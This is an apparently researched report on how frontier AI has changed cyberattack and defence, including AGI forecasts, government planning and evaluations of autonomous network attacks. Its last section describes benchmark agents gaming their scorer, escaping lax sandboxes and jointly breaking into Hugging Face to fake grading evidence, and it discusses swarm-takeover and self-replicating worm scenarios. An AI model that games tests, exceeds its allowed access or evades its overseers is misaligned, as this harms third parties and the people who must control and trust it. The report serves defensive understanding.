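But hacking may be a special case. An exploit either works or it doesn't, so a computer can check millions of attempts and a model can learn from the results. Nobody can check a five-year business plan as quickly. A jump in hacking ability is therefore only modest evidence that AI will soon match people at most intellectual work. This should reassure defenders only a little, since hacking is the ability they have most reason to fear. The objection is stronger against inferring from Mythos that AI will act on its own, because a model that can break into a system won't necessarily do so without being told to.

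Although Amodei expects transformative AI within a year or two, he is mainly asking for protection against dangers that are already emerging. He wants the government to regulate frontier models roughly as it regulates aircraft, with mandatory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that failed. Developers would have to protect their weights, hire people to attack their systems and report serious incidents promptly. He thinks tougher measures may become necessary, perhaps soon, but adds, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves." Nearly all of the duties he proposes would fall on AI developers.

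Anthropic has a stake in this. It promised "substantial financial backing" for its legislative proposal, and it sells the kind of model the essay describes as world-changing. The tests would cost Anthropic money, but they would also burden its competitors, some of which have less to spend.

### What to do with forecasts that disagree

Forecasts still varied very widely in November 2026. That month, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

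| Who | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | People may look back on GPT-6 Astra as AGI | Already here |
| Amodei | "A country of geniuses in a datacenter", if scaling continues | 2027 to 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| US national security practitioners (median) | Human-level AI in all domains | 2032 |
| Ege Erdil (median) | Full automation | 2040 |
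| Jon Lindsay | One system that exceeds people in all cognitive areas | Almost certainly not by 2041 |

Averaging these dates would be a mistake because they refer to different events. Full automation, for example, probably requires people to adopt AI throughout the economy, which could take years after AI becomes capable enough. Some of the disagreement would disappear if everyone forecast the same event.

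The median is also the wrong number to use for a security plan that runs from January 2027 to December 2029, because it doesn't show the chance of an earlier arrival. Erdil's median falls more than ten years after the plan ends, but he also gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, the plan's final year, AI would improve itself so rapidly that it became better than any human expert.

That works out at about 10% a year, twice the chance of a ransomware attack in the earlier example of a firm's budget. But the ransomware figure is the chance of an attack on one particular firm, while Erdil's is the chance of an event somewhere in the world that might or might not harm that firm. The firm therefore can't simply use Erdil's figure as the likelihood in the formula of likelihood times impact.

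With forecasts this far apart, a plan shouldn't depend on any single date. A company that spends heavily on the assumption that AGI will arrive in 2028 may have gained little by 2030, while one that assumes 2040 may have nothing ready if Patel is right. A better approach is to fund no-regret measures and decide in advance which developments would justify spending more. Some decisions also have effects that outlast the plan. A hospital that signs a ten-year contract for patient-records software in 2027 will still be using it in 2036, after most of the dates in the table.

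Forecasters' past performance gives little reason to trust any of the dates. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. More recent errors have often gone the other way. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but has since moved to a much earlier date, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics. A plan that followed Patel's forecasts would have needed rewriting within its first year. Errors in both directions are as much a reason to doubt a late date as an early one, though people sometimes cite failed predictions like Simon's as a reason to ignore AGI.

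Commercial interest explains only part of the spread in the forecasts. Amodei and Brockman run companies that benefit when investors believe AGI is near, and their dates are the earliest in the table. Without those two forecasts, the range is still 2030 to some time after 2041.

### Has any government been told to plan for AGI?

Congress has told the Pentagon to plan for AGI. Four months after chairing the hearing at which Mitre testified, Rounds (2025) introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". A version became law in December 2025 as section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 defence act. By then the committee had been renamed the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee", but its instructions still included AGI. In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, the advocacy group ARI counts the committee as one of its victories.

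The law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), puts the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in charge of the committee, which also includes the second-ranking officers of the armed services. The committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that approach or achieve AGI. It must also study how AI might develop, what adversaries are doing, whether commanders could override such systems, and how to defend against hostile use of them. It must meet at least once every three months.

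It is much less clear whether the Pentagon has done any of this. The law required it to establish the committee by 1 April 2026. As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public evidence that it had done so or that the committee had met. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either, so it may have acted without saying so publicly. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a staff briefing on the plans within 60 days.

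The committee has no staff or budget of its own, and it might meet only three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will delegate the work to subordinates, who may write a report that satisfies Congress but postpones the hard disagreements. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the report, which could be the committee's most useful work for private defenders, because few companies can afford to write their own AGI threat model. After reporting, the committee has eleven months to act on its findings before it expires by law.

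The Pentagon has struggled to staff related work. The office it chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions, GAO finds* (Oliverio, 2026).

Official announcements can make it seem that much more is happening than actually is. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the US government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general, and that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. The Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office" but said that the mission had not changed (Military AI, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*, 2026).

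The White House also has a Super Intelligence Force to implement an accord with six frontier AI developers (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). These names are not evidence that anyone is planning for AI that far exceeds human experts.

In June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) made a more detailed proposal in the House of Representatives for an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" at the Pentagon. Its staff would define tiers of AGI by what a system can do, including hacking, deceiving people and acting without supervision. Definitions based on general intelligence can leave those abilities out. Staff would also rehearse crises, write response plans for them, and look for gaps in the department's legal powers and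 personnel that would hinder a response.

This exercise is much more practical for security teams than most advice about AGI. A company could run a small version in an afternoon, without waiting for Congress. It might ask who on the staff could shut down an AI agent at three in the morning if the agent had an administrator's password and ignored an instruction to stop.

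## How far has AI already changed attack and defence?

AI models can now take over a small simulated company network without human help, and real attackers have handed much of their routine work to AI. Defenders use similar models to look for flaws in their own software and are finding many more than they can fix.

Evidence about what models can do comes from tests in which researchers choose the conditions, while evidence about what attackers do comes from investigations of actual break-ins. Criminals may do worse than a test suggests because they can't get the model that was tested, or better because a skilled person is steering the model they use.

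### Measuring a hacker

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag tasks, which human hackers also solve in competitions. The tester hides some text, the "flag", in a deliberately flawed program or website, and the model has to exploit the flaw to read it. Scoring is easy because the model either produces the flag or doesn't. But each task is a self-contained puzzle, while a real break-in involves a long chain of steps, most with no guarantee that a solution exists.

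Researchers use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines, to test whether a model can carry out a longer attack. The model has to plan the attack, move from one machine to the next and recover when something fails. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a range called The Last Ones. It simulates the network of a small, weakly defended company, and a full attack on it takes 32 steps.

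To compare models over time, AISI also estimates how long a task can take a human expert before a model's success rate drops below 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the method. The institute timed human experts on more than a third of its short tasks and asked experts to estimate the times for the rest. The limit for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, was 16 minutes.

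In November 2025 AISI estimated that this figure was doubling every eight months for the best models. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. In a year, a figure of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about an hour and a half at the faster one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend.

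By then the test was almost too easy for the models. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test could not show how long a task would have to be before the model began to fail. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Without the limit, success rates are too high for the calculation to work. The limit makes the best models look weaker than they are. Errors in the human times could make the estimates too high or too low.

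Defenders also need to know how soon criminals will have a model like Mythos Preview. Criminals will most likely get one as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. AISI's 2025 tests found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the most advanced models at hacking, and a later comparison found smaller gaps. It covers progress only up to February 2026, and AISI warns that it is not a prediction of whether open-weight models will match Mythos Preview.

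### Was Mythos a leap?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model and up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could secure important software before attackers had anything comparable. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this approach "differential access".

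Few outsiders could test Mythos, and many people suspected hype. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, made an alarming video about the model within days of its announcement, but later put the odds that its abilities had been overstated at "50/50" (Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

The most careful public attempt to answer this question is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in June 2026. It treats finding a flaw and building a working exploit as separate skills and reaches a different conclusion about each.

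On exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3 to 13 months, so the jump is probably real but its size is uncertain. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend. Epoch AI says some sceptics had thought the two models were about equal because they had seen results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or had used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

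Progress in finding flaws is harder to judge, because the best models had already mastered every public benchmark for it that Epoch AI knew of. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations had publicly recorded. The count was about 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. Given the $100 million, this increase doesn't prove that AI made a leap. Organisations that suddenly spend far more on searching will find more flaws, even with last year's model.

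Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, reported that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (attacking one's own systems to find weaknesses) in under three weeks. Mozilla, another partner and the maker of the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Neither company is a neutral judge, since both had privileged access and Palo Alto sells security products.

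The best counterexample to the claim that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws is curl, a free data-transfer program that is among the most heavily audited in the world. Mythos found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that the model did better than earlier tools. But the maintainers had already run several AI scanners over the code, so there was probably little left to find. This suggests that AI had become very good at finding flaws before Mythos existed.

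Epoch AI concludes that the model is better in this area mostly because it raises fewer false alarms and judges more accurately which flaws are serious. This matters because a person has to check every report, and false alarms take up time they need for repairs.

### Twelve out of twelve

OpenAI's next models made the argument about Mythos look dated. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from the institute's hardest range so far, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. Zero Energy follows many standard defensive practices and, unlike The Last Ones, has no planted route for the attacker to find. AISI told the model to take administrative control of the research part of the network and gave it no further guidance.

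| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared this with the five months AISI spent building the range, but solving a test and building one are different tasks, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. Nobody has published a time for human attackers on Zero Energy. Still, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

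To get in, the models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI was most struck by this behaviour, which it had not seen in its ranges before. It matters to defenders because a model that only repeats known techniques fails against a network that blocks them all.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the training and filters that make the public versions refuse to help with hacking. One of Windows' password protections was also off, because it worked badly in the simulation. A setup mistake let the models reach internal systems without breaking through the outer ones, so they began more like an intruder who is already inside the network. The network was small and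 had no cloud services, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

The biggest difference is that Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than fifteen hours, so a hospital with a night shift in its security operations centre would have had that long to spot something wrong.

Another test suggests that detecting such attacks might be feasible. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular found that the model succeeded in all of the company's short network-attack challenges, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score for avoiding detection was barely higher, at 52% compared with Sol's 51%. Defenders shouldn't count on this gap between attacking and hiding to last, but for now it is a good reason to spend money on monitoring.

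Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", while AISI's result seems to show the same model beating a hardened network. The two organisations probably mean different things by "hardened". The difference matters because OpenAI uses the word to define "Critical", its top danger rating for hacking. A model can receive that rating if it devises and carries out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical, but anyone who thinks Zero Energy was too weakly defended to count as hardened could reasonably disagree.

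That argument was still unsettled when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told all organisations, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that progress in frontier models had changed their risk. Zero Energy is a fairly close match for a company whose network nobody monitors at night.

### What attackers have done so far

Investigators have a harder job than testers. An AI company can see how its own customers use its models, but not how anyone uses a rival's model or a downloaded one. It also chooses what to publish.

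The argument over autonomous attacks began with an operation described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six decisions per campaign.

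Critics complained that Anthropic had published no technical evidence, such as samples of the attackers' code or the internet addresses they used. Without it, other defenders could not check the account or search their own networks for the same intruders. The critics also wondered why Chinese spies would run a secret operation through an American company that could read their requests, when China has many models of its own.

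The complaint about evidence is fair. The puzzle about motive is weaker, since the spies may have thought that Claude was better. A more basic problem is that "80% to 90%" is a share of the work, and the few decisions left to people included whether to go ahead with an attack and what to steal. Claude also sometimes overstated its findings or made them up, so somebody had to check them. The campaign was highly automated, but calling it autonomous goes too far.

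In May 2026 Google reported finding a criminal with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop, the first such case it had identified. The criminal planned to use the exploit against many victims, but Google may have prevented the attack by discovering the exploit early (Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks*).

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in September, describes a case whose main novelty was speed. A criminal broke into an organisation's cloud account and used it to run a group of AI agents. The criminal used a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and some prepared instructions to plan, build and run an operation that stole thousands of other people's login credentials, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. All of this took less than six hours.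 Credential theft is an old problem, and multi-factor login would have made many of the stolen credentials useless. But a security team that reviews its alerts once a day would not have seen them until the operation was over.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same month, covers misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a spy whom Anthropic links to Russia targeted more than twenty organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole drone technology and diplomatic mail. AI agents checked whether security products could detect the spy's malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until the products could no longer detect it.

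Detecting a malicious program by its pattern used to force the attacker to spend days or weeks writing a new one. If AI can do the rewriting automatically, this defence is weaker, because the defender may now be slower than the attacker. Monitoring for suspicious behaviour, such as an account that exports a whole mailbox at night, should remain more effective because the intruder still has to use the access.

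Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. One intruder used a single token stolen from a developer to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another took login tokens belonging to more than forty companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Some of the attackers broke into a supplier and used its access to reach its customers, as in the Drift case of 2025.

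In most of the hacking operations that Anthropic describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In every operation, the attackers used Anthropic's less capable models rather than Mythos or Fable. This could reassure defenders, since the safeguards on the stronger models may be working, but it could also worry them that attackers got this far without those models. Anthropic can report only the misuse it catches.

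It picked these cases because they were remarkable. A broader sample comes from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Verizon, which used some of the results in its annual report on breaches, drew the reassuring conclusion that attackers were mostly using AI for well-known techniques. Anthropic emphasised that attackers had begun to use AI in the later and more complicated stages of a break-in. Both can be true, because moving through a network after getting in is an old technique, but it used to require a patient and experienced person.

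In November Google reported what it considered the first fully automated AI cyberattack, by Russian-speaking hackers using a system called "exploit_agent". Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave many traces. This matches Irregular's detection results and is more persuasive than a test because these attackers had strong reasons to stay hidden.

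### Finding outruns fixing

Defenders have the same models, and the clearest sign is the number of flaws being found. More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the surge to AI. It also found that the share of flaws attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

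The share of flaws that are exploited has held steady at 1.4%, but the number of exploited flaws, which is what security teams have to deal with, has about doubled. The 2026 total for all flaws is more than double the 2025 total, so the 2025 total was below 50,000, and 1.4% of that is fewer than 700 exploited flaws. The same share for 2026 gives at least 1,400, with six weeks of the year left.

Nobody knows in advance which 1.4% of flaws attackers will choose, so a security team has to sort through more than twice as many to find them. The increase doesn't mean that attacks have doubled, because one exploited flaw may affect three companies or thirty thousand. Software hasn't become twice as bad either. Most of these flaws had been there for years, and somebody has to find a flaw before anyone can fix it.

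Large software makers can keep up, at least in issuing fixes. In October alone Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws, more than in any earlier full year, and it credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). This is probably the best evidence that AI is helping defenders. Each fix removes a way into the computers that install it, but it also gives attackers a hint about where to look on computers that haven't. Even before this increase, organisations were taking a median of 43 days to fix critical flaws.

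Smaller projects are in more trouble. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% of the total were therefore marked as fixed. The ledger may be out of date, and some of the reports were presumably recent, but even if maintainers had fixed five times as many flaws as it shows, nearly four-fifths would still be open.

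Suppose the volunteers behind a free program can fix 20 flaws a month and usually receive 15 reports, so they have no backlog. If AI raises the reports to 40 a month, they fall behind by 20 every month, and after half a year they have 120 known flaws left to fix. An attacker with a similar model may find one of these flaws within weeks, whereas before AI it might have stayed hidden for another decade.

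Defenders are better placed when the people who find a flaw also own the system. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for mistakes in the setup of its own cloud platform, and found and fixed several real ones. It didn't need anyone else's permission or a supplier's patch. A hospital can do the same with its own network settings, but it still has to wait for the makers of its scanners and records software to fix flaws in those products.

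Many defenders also found that frontier models refused their requests, because a request to test a flaw looks much the same whether a defender or an attacker sends it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions. Vetting works well for a bank with a large security department, but two people at a regional hospital may not find time to apply, or know what to do with the model if they get it.

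### Did any of this take AGI?

In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus says Mythos probably isn't AGI and calls the question a "red herring". In his view, AI doesn't have to be AGI to cause harm.

The attacks on record support his view. The ShinyHunters affiliates and the Russian-linked spy used models that hardly anyone would call AGI. A CISO who waited for AGI before worrying about AI would have missed these attacks.

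The other reading of these events is that AGI is arriving unevenly and reached security early. Mythos Preview and both Astra models are general-purpose systems, and Greg Brockman thought people might look back on GPT-6 Astra as AGI. In April, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *Claude Mythos #3* that AI's cybersecurity skills had crossed a threshold and become "quite scary". He did not think its other abilities were similarly scary yet, but he wasn't sure. If he is right, AI crosses such thresholds one after another as it improves in general, and it crossed the one for hacking early because a computer can check whether an exploit works.

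AISI's figures give this some support. The length of hacking tasks that models could do was doubling every 4.7 months, and METR's results for ordinary software engineering imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. If developers had taught their models hacking as a separate skill, there would be no particular reason to expect the two rates to be so close. But hacking consists largely of programming, so the match is weak evidence of how soon AI will be dangerous in biology or good at running a company.

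Stronger support comes from how attackers used AI. Anthropic argues that using AI throughout an operation is more dangerous than using it to write exploits. The Russian-linked spy used it to research targets, set up phishing emails, organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data and work out how a drone's vision system was built. A machine that could only find flaws, even at a superhuman level, could have done almost none of this. The models' generality made these attacks worse, although they were still far from matching people at most intellectual work.

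So Marcus is right about threat models. A team should plan for what attackers can do with AI, and "AGI" adds nothing to that description. But the idea of general ability is useful for forecasting, because a model that gets much better at programming will probably get better at hacking too, and news of the improvement will come out long before any investigator writes up an attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every run at Zero Energy, though AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all of its runs.

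## Could AI agents themselves become the attackers?

AI agents have already carried out an attack that nobody told them to make. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in breaking into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Two months later, Dario Amodei warned that a swarm of more capable agents, working together and sharing information, might take over the whole internet. Such a takeover is much more doubtful, largely because the swarm would need a lot of computing power that nobody could switch off. Experiments that Anthropic published in October suggest a way around that obstacle, but only for models much weaker than the ones Amodei had in mind.

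### Five days in July

The fullest independent account of the attack is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI studying more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

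On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a known flaw in a program to capture a flag. OpenAI meant every agent to work alone. But some tasks were impossible by mistake, because the flaw offered no way in, and agents stuck on those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. While doing so, they discovered one another and set up a message board.

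About 1,200 agents used the board over the next five days. At first they mostly asked each other for help. Soon dozens or hundreds of them were working on joint projects to fool the automated scorer, and one agent was handing out about a tenth of the assignments. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to that agent. On 11 July one of the projects turned into an attack on Hugging Face. By that afternoon about 700 agents had joined, the vast majority of those using the board at the time. They used stolen credentials to get into the company's servers, according to ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). The attack wound down on 12 July after many of the agents' runs ended at once, for reasons the investigators don't know.

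The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag improperly, so they looked for a way to fake the evidence. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed without attacking anyone.

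No one at Hugging Face could reasonably have listed agents at another company that had misunderstood how their test was marked as a threat in a threat model. Security teams can usually give some reason why an attacker would choose their organisation, but Hugging Face's team would have had almost no basis for predicting this attack from a motive.

The investigation has limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had AI agents read much of them, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. Some of the communication of the agents under investigation was also missing from the data. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. The figures of 1,200 and 700 are therefore estimates, but there is no real doubt that the board existed or that the attack happened.

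To work this out, the investigators used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, which they received free. Lee adds that OpenAI estimated its own clean-up took three million hours on GPUs, the kind of chip that runs AI models. *Fortune*'s sources priced that at between $4 million and $15 million. Neither figure includes Hugging Face's costs, and nobody has published what the attack itself cost to run.

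### Warning shot or negligence?

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Cotra warns in the subtitle of a personal essay, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that this warning shot "might be the last one we get". Presumably the next group of agents might do much more damage, or hide it better. Researchers also doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

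Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne, who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, considers the attack an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue. California's lawsuit, filed in November, similarly alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and communicated because they had been rewarded for it. He called the security of the sandboxes "extremely lax" and said no security engineer would have let the system run.

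Misra is right about the sandboxes, since agents that OpenAI wanted to keep apart spent five days talking to each other. His point about training is harder to assess, because the METR investigation didn't cover how OpenAI had trained the agents. Training may well have rewarded them for passing tests by whatever means worked. But in the transcripts, agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. If training produces this behaviour, a company that gives such an agent access to its own systems has little reason to feel reassured.

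The incident can be both negligence and a "warning shot", since an escape made possible by poor containment still shows that agents can be dangerous. People who use these two descriptions disagree about whether a better sandbox would end the problem. Guerrero-Saade and Misra treat containment as ordinary engineering that OpenAI failed to do. The researchers who spoke of a warning shot expect more capable agents to find more ways out, so containment would have to work every time against repeated attempts.

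Carelessness on this scale also seems common. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Johnson mentions a similar escape at Meta. If negligence explains all of these incidents, several of the world's best-funded AI developers have been negligent, and other organisations would be unwise to assume it won't happen again.

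### What Amodei actually warned of

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the July attack did little damage only because the agents weren't capable enough, and that a more capable swarm with the same disregard for its instructions could have been catastrophic. He worried that within six to twelve months (between March and September 2027), such a swarm might be able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", with potential damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. He used this warning to argue that AI companies should slow down, starting with outside evaluators who work inside each company.

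He described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that sacrificed themselves for the group, but the transcripts support a milder claim. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest, though some of them expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose.

The essay doesn't explain how a swarm would take over the internet. Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first head, called the scenario "a thought experiment masquerading as an evidence-based warning", as Brenner reports. Numa Dhamani, who leads machine learning at the mobile security company iVerify, asked what "take over" would mean in practice. It could mean controlling every connected device, which is close to impossible, or controlling enough devices and services to knock almost anything offline at will while resisting removal. Only the weaker meaning is worth testing in detail.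 Even to achieve that, a swarm would have to break in at scale, cope with many kinds of system, stay hidden, obtain computing power and survive attempts to remove it.

### Breaking in at scale

Breaking into many machines is the part with the most precedent. The Morris worm, a self-copying program that a student released in 1988, infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours, according to security researcher Marcus Hutchins's *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026). The internet was tiny then, but the Mirai botnet did something similar on a much larger one in 2016. Mirai infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and more than 600,000 at its peak, according to *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese explainer on Amodei's warning. Its early version broke in by trying just 64 common combinations of username and password.

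Mirai spread so well because hundreds of thousands of owners had never changed the factory password, a weakness that a bank's servers don't share. Martin mainly objects that the botnet scenario ignores thirty years of defences, including network segmentation, monitoring, software that blocks suspicious programs on each computer, and teams who respond to break-ins. Greg Notch of Expel, who has yet to see an attack path, calls the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched".

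Rahul Madduluri, chief technology officer of the security company Doppel, replies that a swarm could have a global effect by compromising only a few widely used software providers, without defeating everyone's defences. He also told Sabin that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars' worth of damage. The first claim has good precedent. In 2024 a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, and the Drift thefts of 2025 also spread through a single supplier.

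These cases are better evidence that an attacker could disrupt computers than that one could control them. CrowdStrike's update crashed computers but didn't give anyone control of them. An attacker who wanted control would have to send out a malicious update that left the computers running, then keep control while the provider and its customers tried to remove the update.

AI may also help attackers find new flaws in software that many people use. Researchers at the security company Calif used AI models to help build a worm that could hijack accounts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, and spread to the victim's contacts without anyone clicking on anything. The researchers directed the project themselves. But a flaw of that kind in an app with over a billion users would let an attacker break into many accounts without relying on default passwords. A swarm could therefore plausibly break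 into millions of accounts or devices, though that is still short of Amodei's "entire internet".

### Many kinds of machine

Dhamani's strongest objection is that the internet is made up of very different networks and technologies. An exploit for one maker's router usually doesn't work on another's, and ordinary malware can use only the exploits its author included. Martin also sees no credible account of how one swarm would take and keep control across so many operating systems, security products and defensive teams.

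Unlike ordinary malware, an AI agent can examine an unfamiliar machine and try something new. The research group site cleverhans describes a worm built around a language model small enough to run on a single GPU. The researchers released it in a test network of servers, workstations and household devices. Copies of the worm on weak machines sent their queries to copies on hijacked machines with GPUs, so even an infected thermostat could use a capable model to choose the next target.

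Jack Nelson, the CISO of the software company Ivanti, told Sabin that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous", because thousands of agents making good-enough decisions at machine speed could cause serious disruption. If agents tried a million company networks and got into only one in fifty, they would still compromise 20,000 companies.

That example also shows why Nelson doesn't refute Dhamani. The internet's variety would protect 980,000 of those companies, which is a good reason to doubt a total takeover. But it wouldn't protect the other 20,000, and no company can know in advance which group it will be in.

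### Staying out of sight

A swarm that moved large models around a company's network would be easy to notice. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* point out that modern language models take up hundreds of gigabytes, so copying one across a monitored network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. A 500-gigabyte model would take more than two days to send at 20 megabits a second, a plausible upload speed for a home connection.

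Lee doesn't expect spies to hand their most delicate operations to AI agents. His examples are Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, two Chinese hacking groups whose work depends on staying hidden inside networks for years. The automated attack tools that investigators have described so far tend to leave many traces, which supports his view.

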